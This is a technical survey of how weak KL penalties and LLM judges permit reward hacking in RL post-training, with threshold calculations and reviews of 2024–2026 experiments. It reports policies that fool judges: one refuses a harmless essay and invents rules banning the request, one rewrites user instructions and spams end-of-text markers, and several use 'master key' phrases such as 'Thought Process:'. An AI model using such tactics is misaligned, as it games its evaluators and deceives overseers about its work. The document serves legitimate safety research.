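*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) checked this formula in a small simulation. One answer earned 0.75, and another earned 1.0 but was about seven times rarer under the reference model. The formula predicts that the policy will switch to the rarer answer once $\beta$ falls below 0.132. The trained policies switched between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

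### A one-in-a-million exploit

Suppose some phrase fools an LLM judge. Responses containing it have a total probability of one in a million under the reference model and get a reward of 1.0, while ordinary answers get 0.6. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with penalty coefficient $\beta$, the odds of the exploit against ordinary answers are $10^{-6} \times e^{0.4/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds of the exploit | Share of responses |
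|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 0.04 | 0.022 | 2.2% |
| 0.03 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 0.025 | 8.9 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 485 | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | about $10^{168}$ | practically 100% |

The odds are even at $\beta = 0.4/13.8$, or about 0.029, where 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. A policy that always uses the exploit has a KL distance of 13.8 nats, so it gains 0.4 in reward and incurs a penalty of $13.8\beta$. Its net gain is positive whenever $\beta$ is below 0.029. A distance of 13.8 nats would not look alarming on a training plot, since it is well within the range of Anthropic's 2022 runs.

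In general, the threshold is the reward gap divided by $\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is the exploit's probability under the reference model. Because of the logarithm, rarity lowers the threshold only slightly. An exploit a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, still has a threshold of 0.019. Halving the reward gap instead lowers it to 0.014, and if ordinary answers earned 0.9, it would be 0.007. The same exploit therefore has the highest threshold on prompts where ordinary answers earn low rewards.

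When two responses earn the same reward, $\beta$ drops out of the formula and their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. An exploit that earns no more than a good answer would remain rare at the optimum, however weak the penalty is.

A very small coefficient has almost no effect on where training ends. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, a policy that always uses the exploit incurs a KL penalty of 0.014, about 3% of the reward it gains. Even a reward gap of 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by about $10^{43}$.

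### What GRPO does to the coefficient

These thresholds assume that training uses the unnormalized reward, but GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$. Maximizing $r/\sigma$ minus $\beta$ times the KL distance is the same as maximizing $r$ minus $\beta\sigma$ times that distance, so the effective coefficient is $\beta\sigma$. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so normalization at least halves the coefficient for a judge that scores on that scale. If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation above 1, normalization strengthens the penalty.

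In a group of 16 responses with one exploit and 15 ordinary answers, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.097. A nominal $\beta$ of 0.04 then has an effective value of 0.004, far below the threshold of 0.029. If the exploit earned only 0.61, the standard deviation and the effective $\beta$ would both shrink by a factor of 40. A narrower reward gap protects the policy under the plain objective, but not here unless the other rewards in the group also vary.

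Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derived the policies that GRPO would leave unchanged, ignoring clipping. With two possible answers and very large groups, the answer with the higher reward ends up with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, however rare it was at the start. At $\beta = 0.04$, the default in Hugging Face's TRL at the time, this lower bound is 99.8%. With the same coefficient, the plain objective gives the one-in-a-million exploit a probability of only 2.2%. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes normalization differently, as making GRPO in effect maximize $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$ when rewards are two-valued. This accounts for the extra weight GRPO puts on very easy and very hard questions.

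Removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, would not by itself restore the plain optimum. Vojnovic and Yun also show that GRPO's penalty affects the policy as if the KL divergence were taken in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. That divergence heavily penalizes a policy for completely abandoning ordinary answers, but hardly at all for making a rare one common. In the example, with $\beta = 0.04$ and no division, under their condition the exploit still makes up about 90% of responses.

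The cause is the estimate $u - \log u - 1$ that GRPO uses for the penalty. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients of several such estimates. With the true KL divergence, the pull back toward the reference model grows with the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become. With GRPO's estimate, it levels off at one. When the exploit makes up half of all responses, the pull is 13.1 with the true KL divergence and almost exactly 1 with GRPO's estimate. These figures are for a whole response treated as a single choice, but GRPO applies its penalty to each token. If the exploit consists of six tokens that each rise from a probability of 0.1 to 0.9, the six pulls under GRPO's estimate add up to about 5, so the penalty is weaker than it should be but not as weak as in the single-choice case.

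The recommended loss is half the squared log-ratio, which has the correct gradient when the current policy generated the samples. A coefficient that is safe in PPO, which subtracts the log-ratio from the reward, may therefore fail in GRPO.

### Why a run may stop short of the optimum

A real run ends after a limited number of steps. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that under idealized learning dynamics without a penalty, the logarithm of the odds between two outcomes changes linearly with time. The KL penalty merely opposes this movement, and the paper notes that it needs careful tuning to do so. With the penalty included, the log-odds of the exploit rise by

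$$L(t) = \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}\left(1 - e^{-\beta t}\right)$$

after training time $t$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. The exploit reaches even odds when $L$ is 13.8. At $\beta = 0.001$ this takes only 2% longer than with no penalty, and at 0.02 it takes 70% longer. At 0.05 it never happens, because $L$ can't exceed 8. A coefficient below the threshold only delays the exploit, and one far below it barely does that.

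These dynamics assume that every update accounts for every possible response, however rare. In practice, a policy learns only from the responses it samples. In a run of a million responses, an exploit with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of never appearing if its probability doesn't change. Groups without it provide no signal in its favor, so even a KL-free run could miss it.

Training is much more likely to find an exploit that it can reach in steps. Suppose the exploit combines three independent habits, such as a flattering opening, a confident tone and a claim to have checked the answer. Each appears in 1% of the reference model's responses and raises the grade by a third of the full 0.4. All three appear together in only one response in a million, but about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one response with a given habit. GRPO can reinforce each habit separately,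 and as one becomes common, so do its combinations with the others. The threshold for each habit is $0.133/4.6$, again 0.029, so the intermediate steps affect how quickly training finds the exploit but not where the optimum lies. If the grade rose only when all three habits occurred together, GRPO could again not reinforce the exploit until the one-in-a-million response was sampled.

A neural network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a policy that can put all its probability on one correct answer but can't reproduce the reference model's full range of correct answers. As $\beta$ shrinks, any advantage in correctness eventually outweighs closeness to the reference model, and training tends toward fewer outputs. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. The same reasoning suggests that if the judge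 is exploitable, a weakly penalized policy could settle on one exploit even when several earn the same grade.

### When the reward error has heavy tails

So far we have assumed that the exploit earns a fixed reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) studied rewards with no upper limit. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error. How well a KL penalty protects against this error depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

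With a heavy-tailed reward, some policy can reach any average proxy reward at any KL distance above zero, however small. The proof constructs such a policy by making extreme rewards slightly more common. For example, if the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, a policy could raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Its average reward would rise by at least about 1, at a KL distance of only 0.013 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in a million would increase the average by at least as much, at a distance of only 0.00003 nats. Nearly all the policy's responses would be the same as before, so their average quality need not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

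If the reward is light-tailed, the largest possible gain in average reward shrinks to zero as the KL distance does. For a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of one, a KL distance of 0.013 nats allows a gain of at most 0.16.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of quality and quality has no upper limit, the quality of the optimal policy grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero, so a weaker penalty is always better in the long run. This extends the argument by Gao and colleagues that independent noise alone can't make quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the measured falls most likely occur because error and quality are not independent in real reward models.

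They give an example of how much this matters. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores responses more than one standard deviation from the average exactly right, but its error on the rest is normally distributed with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet selecting for higher and higher scores eventually yields responses of average quality, because misjudged middling responses reach extreme scores more often than excellent ones do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* concludes that almost any outcome is possible without independence.

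Kwa and colleagues also tested the tails of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model overrates and found one that scored about 1.9 above the chat model's average. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

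This is because the sequence was extremely improbable, with a log-probability of about −1,340. Its threshold is therefore $1.9/1{,}340$, so a $\beta$ of 0.0014 would keep it rare under the plain objective. For a fluent phrase with a probability of one in a million and the same reward gap, the threshold would be almost a hundred times higher. A KL penalty is therefore good at keeping a policy from producing gibberish but much worse at preventing exploits that read like normal text.

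The researchers acknowledge limits to the heavy-tailed result. It shows that bad policies with high rewards exist close to the reference model, but not that training will find them. They think it more likely that reward and KL distance would both keep growing. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. An LLM judge that grades from 0 to 1 gives a bounded reward, and in GRPO no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$ responses, however extreme the reward. But a bound doesn't prevent ordinary exploitation, since the reward in the threshold example is also bounded.

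### Correlated proxies and the case for chi-squared

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead assumes a "reasonable proxy", meaning a reward that correlates with the true reward on the reference model's responses. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference model. In one example, a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes under normal driving. A policy trained to maximize speed makes cars block the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars stuck behind the blockage never arrive.

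They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Let $c$ be the correlation, and let $g_{\text{proxy}}$ and $g_{\text{true}}$ be the policy's gains over the reference model, each in standard deviations of the reward under that model. Then

$$g_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(g_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

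The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures drift by averaging the ratio of the two probabilities, while KL distance averages the ratio's logarithm, so $\chi^2$ is far more sensitive to rare responses that become common. A policy that always uses the one-in-a-million exploit has a KL distance of 13.8 nats but a $\chi^2$ of about a million. A policy that discards the worse half of its ordinary responses has a KL distance of 0.69 nats and a $\chi^2$ of 1.

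Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose subtracting $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the reward, where $\lambda$ is a coefficient like $\beta$. In the threshold example, the penalty outweighs the exploit's gain in reward for any $\lambda$ above 0.0004. With $\lambda$ near that value, the penalty for discarding the worse half of the ordinary responses is only about 0.0004. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer lowers the threshold for $\lambda$ by a factor of 32, whereas it lowers the KL penalty's threshold by a third.

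The guarantee's conditions are hard to meet, though. The proxy gain can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and with a correlation of 0.5 the bound is positive only if the gain is at least 87% of that maximum. Developers also rarely know the correlation. The theorem can show that a policy has improved, but Laidlaw and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee such a policy exists.

The penalties were tested on a language model, with a larger reward model providing the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Using either penalty was clearly better than using none, but scores with the KL penalty varied by 0.27 between runs, more than the gap between the two penalties, so it is uncertain whether chi-squared is better. Both penalty scores come from the best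 coefficient for that penalty, which would be harder to find without the true reward.

For a chatbot that gives one answer, penalizing changes in the distribution of responses is enough. When a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, small changes in its choices can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing only changes in the choices then gives almost no guarantee, and they recommend penalizing changes in the situations the model reaches.

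In a reply, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. Measured in standard deviations, such a reward is $c$ times the proxy plus an unrelated part, and the worst case makes the unrelated part as harmful as the policy's drift allows:

$$g_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; c\, g_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

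Their method had better worst-case results than the earlier one in five test environments. This bound is tighter than the original, but it becomes positive at the same proxy gain, so it doesn't prove that any additional policies are improvements. They also point out that the correlation doesn't cover behavior the reference model never shows, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. A language model gives every response some probability, which formally satisfies the theorem's condition, but $\chi^2$ can then be so large that the bound is useless.

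*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) also supports replacing the KL penalty. It proves that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization when a policy learns from a fixed set of preferences. Adding chi-squared regularization, a one-line change to DPO, provides a guarantee that KL regularization lacks.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting any Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the proxy reward bounded. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$. Limiting it makes the optimal policy reweight responses in proportion to how far their reward exceeds some cutoff, instead of exponentially. With a cutoff of 0.5, the one-in-a-million exploit would become only five times more likely relative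 to ordinary answers.

The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, raising the proxy scores to powers as high as 10 to create heavy tails. Higher-order penalties reduced proxy reward inflation and kept the proxy better aligned with a stronger reward model than the KL penalty did. They call this a stress test because ordinary reward models usually look light-tailed.

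## What happens when a KL-free policy is trained against an LLM judge?

The calculations so far assume that a judge has a known weakness, so they can't show which weaknesses real judges have or whether policies learn to exploit them during training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using the gold-and-proxy design of Gao and colleagues with LLM judges. They trained policies by GRPO with $\beta = 0$ on general chatbot requests, many of which have no answer that a program could check.

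Training against judges that graded responses immediately produced the familiar rise and fall in quality. When the judges wrote out their reasoning before grading, the gold judge's grades kept rising, but largely because the policies had learned to fool the gold judge too.

### A gold judge and its imitators

The gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, graded each response with a whole number from 0 to 9. The researchers chose it partly because its reasoning is visible, so smaller judges could learn from it. Its prompt ranks close compliance with the user's request above helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. In preliminary runs, policies had begun writing responses designed to trick judges, so the researchers added markers to show where a response begins and ends, and a rule that any text crafted to win a high score counts as very poor.

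The team trained judges on about 164,000 examples graded by the gold judge, using Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. *Non-reasoning judges* learned to output a grade directly. *Reasoning judges*, which the team limited to 8 billion parameters to save compute, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and grades (distillation). They then trained with GRPO, with a reward that fell with the square of the difference between their grade and the gold judge's. GRPO training mainly reduced malformed output, from 5–10% of cases to under 1%.

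The policies started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not trained on. The reward was the average of the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, if the judge gave 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward was 7.4. Averaging separates responses that would otherwise tie, but it also gives GRPO small differences to amplify. At intervals, the training judge and the gold judge both graded the policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

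### Judges that grade immediately

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum grade of 9 from their training judge. The gold judge's grades for the same policies rose at first and then collapsed. Larger training judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold grade, much as larger reward models did in the 2022 experiments, but every policy ended in severe reward hacking, even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this, as the next section describes.

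The judges' test scores gave little indication of this. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 examples using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, up from 41.7 before fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3 and the 4-billion-parameter one scored 85.9. Although the smaller reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the non-reasoning judge did, policies trained against the smaller reasoning judge received much higher gold grades.

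The test responses and the judges' training data came from the same collection of responses by existing models. The agreement scores therefore don't measure how well a judge grades a policy whose outputs have moved far from those responses.

### Judges that reason first

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, training rewards again approached the maximum, but this time the gold grades rose too. The grades rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply, which the researchers took as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold grades eventually fell, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

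The researchers then read responses from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In one example, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy refused, citing platform rules against writing text. It then added a marker suggesting the response was over, and then a note praising the refusal as correct and well explained. Next it invented rules that banned exactly what the user had requested, including the word count, and praised itself again.

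The gold judge treated the invented rules as genuine, so it judged the refusal correct. It found no adversarial content and gave a 9. The researchers inspected 100 of the policy's responses and found that it used this strategy consistently.

They tried to fix the gold judge by changing the format, content and structure of its prompt. They also added rules against this specific pattern, including some in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over other text. None of these changes enabled the gold judge to detect the pattern, even though OpenAI had accounted for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model has to process) when training the model.

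The strategy also earned high scores from a different judge on Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy has 8 billion parameters and refuses to write, yet it scored 89.6% on the benchmark's 250 creative writing prompts, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

The Llama policy did much worse on the benchmark's 500 harder prompts, which include software and mathematics problems, scoring 39.1%. The two Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy on the benchmark, which the researchers attribute to the different starting models. An exploit that works on the training judge therefore doesn't always work as well elsewhere.

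### What made the reasoning judges different

The researchers changed several parts of the judges' training and compared the policies that resulted. Agreement scores again did little to predict the outcome.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold grades during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then collapse |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then collapse |
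| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Keep rising to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Keep rising to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | Rise, then collapse |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Rise, then collapse |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than at low effort, but lower on average than at high effort |

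Reasoning judges produced strong policies only when they were distilled from the gold judge's reasoning. Policies exploited reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone just as they exploited non-reasoning judges. At 4 billion parameters, distillation improved agreement by less than one point, yet training against the distilled judge produced a strong policy. Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, also failed to produce strong policies. It soon gave them much higher grades, while their grades from the gold judge improved only slightly.

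The gold judge can reason at low, medium or high effort, and the judges distilled from these settings wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before giving a grade. Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached high rewards fastest, which is a reason to be wary of a fast-rising reward when comparing judges.

Rubrics did not adequately substitute for reasoning. The gold judge wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge used these lists in training and when grading the policies. Its agreement with the gold judge rose above that of the best reasoning judge, but policies still exploited it. The non-reasoning judge used the criteria to give one overall grade, unlike the rubric systems in medicine and science that grade each criterion separately.

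The last experiment replaced grades with pairwise comparisons. The judge compared each response with the others in its group, and the response's reward was the share of those comparisons it won. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, so training took about six times as long, and the researchers tried it only with 8-billion-parameter judges and the Llama policy. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of test pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Training against the non-reasoning judge again led to severe reward hacking, while training against the reasoning judge led to high grades from the gold judge.

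The policy trained against the pairwise reasoning judge fooled GPT-4.1 even more effectively. It scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard-V2's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on the harder ones, where o3 scored 86.8%. Without the benchmark's adjustment for writing style, the policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%. This policy answered requests instead of refusing them, then rewrote the user's instructions to include detailed requirements that its answer already met. It also added many end-of-text markers and repeated claims that the answer was perfect. In one case, where the user wanted a short script for taking screenshots from a video, GPT-4.1 accepted the invented formatting requirements as the user's own and marked down the baseline's answer for not following them.

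### How far to trust a gold judge

Liu and colleagues' gold judge gave a top score to a refusal to write a harmless essay, so it is better treated as a stronger proxy rather than a measure of true quality. Comparing two judges reveals only the errors they don't share, because an exploit that works on both raises both scores and looks like real improvement.

This may also explain the effect of distillation. A judge that closely copies the gold judge's reasoning probably makes fewer errors of its own, so the errors left for a policy to exploit are mostly ones it shares with the gold judge. The ablations fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning, as well as its grades, can be critical. GPT-4.1 was also fooled, although none of the judges learned from it, so different LLMs share at least part of the weakness.

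A falling gold grade is still good evidence of overoptimization, but unless someone reads the responses or checks them another way, a rise is only weak evidence of improvement.

Math problems allow an independent check because researchers can hide the correct answers from the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own judgments of its answers to grade-school problems. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

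The new errors also fooled judges that were not used in training. Gemma-3-12B accepted 92% of wrong answers, up from 76%, and Qwen3-14B accepted 77%, up from 57%. A panel of three judges from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, went from 44% to 55%. Using one or more other judges as the gold standard would therefore have missed many of the errors. Zhou trained with DPO, which has a built-in KL penalty, so errors that transfer between judges are not unique to KL-free training.

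*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the same kind of problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The judge's acceptance of the policy's answers to these problems rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it.

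| Policy and judge | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Answers correct, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, OLMo-2 1B judge | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% |
| 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5 3B judge | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen2.5 7B judge | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% |

In a control experiment, Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards explain why it didn't improve under the judges. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even in the control, so the judges' rewards can't be said to explain why it didn't improve, though they probably explain the sharp falls in the table.

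Many of the errors the judge accepted looked like ordinary mistakes. In one response, every step was right until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Adding a warning about manipulation to a judge's prompt is unlikely to help with a response like this.

### Judges that compare an answer with a reference

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that LLM judges can fail badly even when they are given the correct answer, which makes judging much easier. They discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy was a 7B Qwen2.5 model and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL distance surged. By the end, 94% of its responses to a new set of questions were just the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the policy's empty responses as correct.

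This run used REINFORCE, a simpler method than GRPO, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01, so it was not KL-free. Under the idealized formula, a penalty this small keeps an exploit worth an extra 0.4 in reward rare only if the exploit's starting probability is below about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. A common opening phrase is almost certainly more probable than that, even as an entire response, so the penalty was probably far too weak to matter.

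Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses, which they call "master keys". Four were a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. The other six were phrases that introduce a solution, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" and the word "Solution" in four languages. They gave each one to a range of judges as the answer to questions from five sets covering mathematics and general knowledge. None of the responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

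| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for any phrase and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judges on 14 kinds of empty answer, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one kind.

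Larger judges were not consistently safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 7B and 14B models combined fairly low false positive rates with accurate grading of ordinary answers, while the 32B and 72B models accepted empty responses more often. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. Removing the question from the prompt cut the largest model's average false positive rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions. For open-ended questions, a judge also often needs to see the question to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

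Prompting the judges to think step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts gave mixed results. The 72-billion-parameter judge's false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7-billion-parameter judge's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges had learned from a stronger judge, which prompting can't replicate.

As Liu and colleagues had also found, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to its robustness. The Qwen2.5-72B judge accepted two-thirds of the empty responses, even though it agreed closely with human graders (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement). The human-graded samples contain few empty responses, such as a single colon, so the kappa score barely reflects this failure.

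### Training a judge to reject empty answers

To make a judge more resistant to empty responses, Zhao and colleagues added examples of them to its training data. They sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each question, and they kept only the first sentence, which usually introduces the problem without solving it. They labeled these sentences incorrect and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined data. They call these judges Master-RMs.

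The smaller Master-RM accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case, although none of the ten phrases was in its training data. Its agreement with human graders rose to 0.90, from 0.80 for the model it started from, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers. The added examples account for only part of the improvement. Another judge built from the same model with only the original 160,000 examples already had a false positive rate of 1.1% on average and 11.5% in the worst case. The additions mainly reduced the worst-case rate.

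These tests used fixed phrases, but training can lead a policy to new ones. A simple search for sentences similar in meaning to the researchers' existing phrases suggests that there are many. One that it found, "Let's do this step by step", fooled GPT-4o on half of the grade-school problems.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* shows why a verifier's better test score may not carry over to training. Fine-tuning raised the verifier's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but the policy learned to fool it with meaningless text. The fine-tuned verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's after about 450 training iterations, while the original, less accurate verifier showed no such problem in training.

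A different verifier, with 3 billion parameters, gave its verdict without writing any reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Reasoning judges have an advantage on chat, but this verifier had a different task. Comparing two answers needs little reasoning, and any text a judge writes before its verdict gives a misleading response more opportunity to influence the verdict.

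A policy may also rarely produce the responses that trigger a judge's flaw. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, which had no KL penalty, the starting policy gave one of the 14 kinds of empty answer in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Three runs from ordinary starting policies against the most vulnerable judge showed no exploitation within 300 steps. When the researchers first added such answers to the policy's fine-tuning data, 12 of 21 runs on hard problems ended in exploitation.

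## Does putting the KL penalty back stop the exploitation?

Restoring the penalty sometimes helps a great deal and sometimes makes no visible difference. In two 2026 experiments, researchers trained policies against an LLM judge with and without the penalty. In one, the penalty raised a policy's final accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. In the other, policies exploited the judge at every penalty strength tested. Nobody has isolated why the results differ, but theory and several smaller studies make some explanations more plausible than others.

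### An experiment in which the penalty helped

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In some runs, a rule checked the final answer against the known one. In others, a judge model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's full response, and it wrote a one-sentence verdict and scored correctness from 1 to 5. Both kinds of run also rewarded responses that followed a required format. The researchers used Dr. GRPO with one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

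| Policy | KL penalty | Test accuracy after training with the rule | Test accuracy after training with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (3.0% at the start) | None | 52.1% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B | β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 24.2% |
| 1.5B (37.5% at the start) | None | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| 1.5B | β = 0.05 | 72.4% | 55.5% |

When the reward came from the rule, the penalty made almost no difference to the larger policy and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by about eight points. This fits the usual argument for dropping the penalty when a program checks the answers. When the reward came from the judge, the larger policy lost nearly all its accuracy without the penalty. With the penalty, it still finished 17 points below the penalized policy that learned from the rule, either because it still exploited the judge somewhat or because the judge's grades were noisy.

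The result for the smaller policy is much weaker. The 3.5-point gain comes from three runs per setting, and accuracy without the penalty had a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs, so the gain could be due to chance. The larger policy had only one run per setting. Its difference of more than 50 points is unlikely to be noise alone, but one pair of runs can't show how reliably the penalty prevents a collapse.

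Ackermann and colleagues found that policies trained without the KL penalty exploited the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and new HTML tags. They reused the KL coefficient of 0.05 from their reward-model experiments without tuning it for these problems, so another value might have protected accuracy better.

### An experiment in which it did not

Liu and colleagues, whose chat policies learned to fool a gold judge, also tested the KL penalty. They used their largest non-reasoning judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, with the Llama-3.1-8B policy, and set the penalty coefficient β to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every value. They note that this agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty brought no measurable gain in gold reward.

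They write that policies reach high rewards from the training judge when the coefficient is "larger than 0.01". This may be a slip for "smaller", since a stronger penalty should make high rewards harder to reach. If so, the two strongest penalties did restrain the training reward but still failed to protect quality. The conclusion about the gold grades is the same on either reading.

| | Ackermann and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
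|---|---|---|
| Task | Grade-school math | General chat requests |
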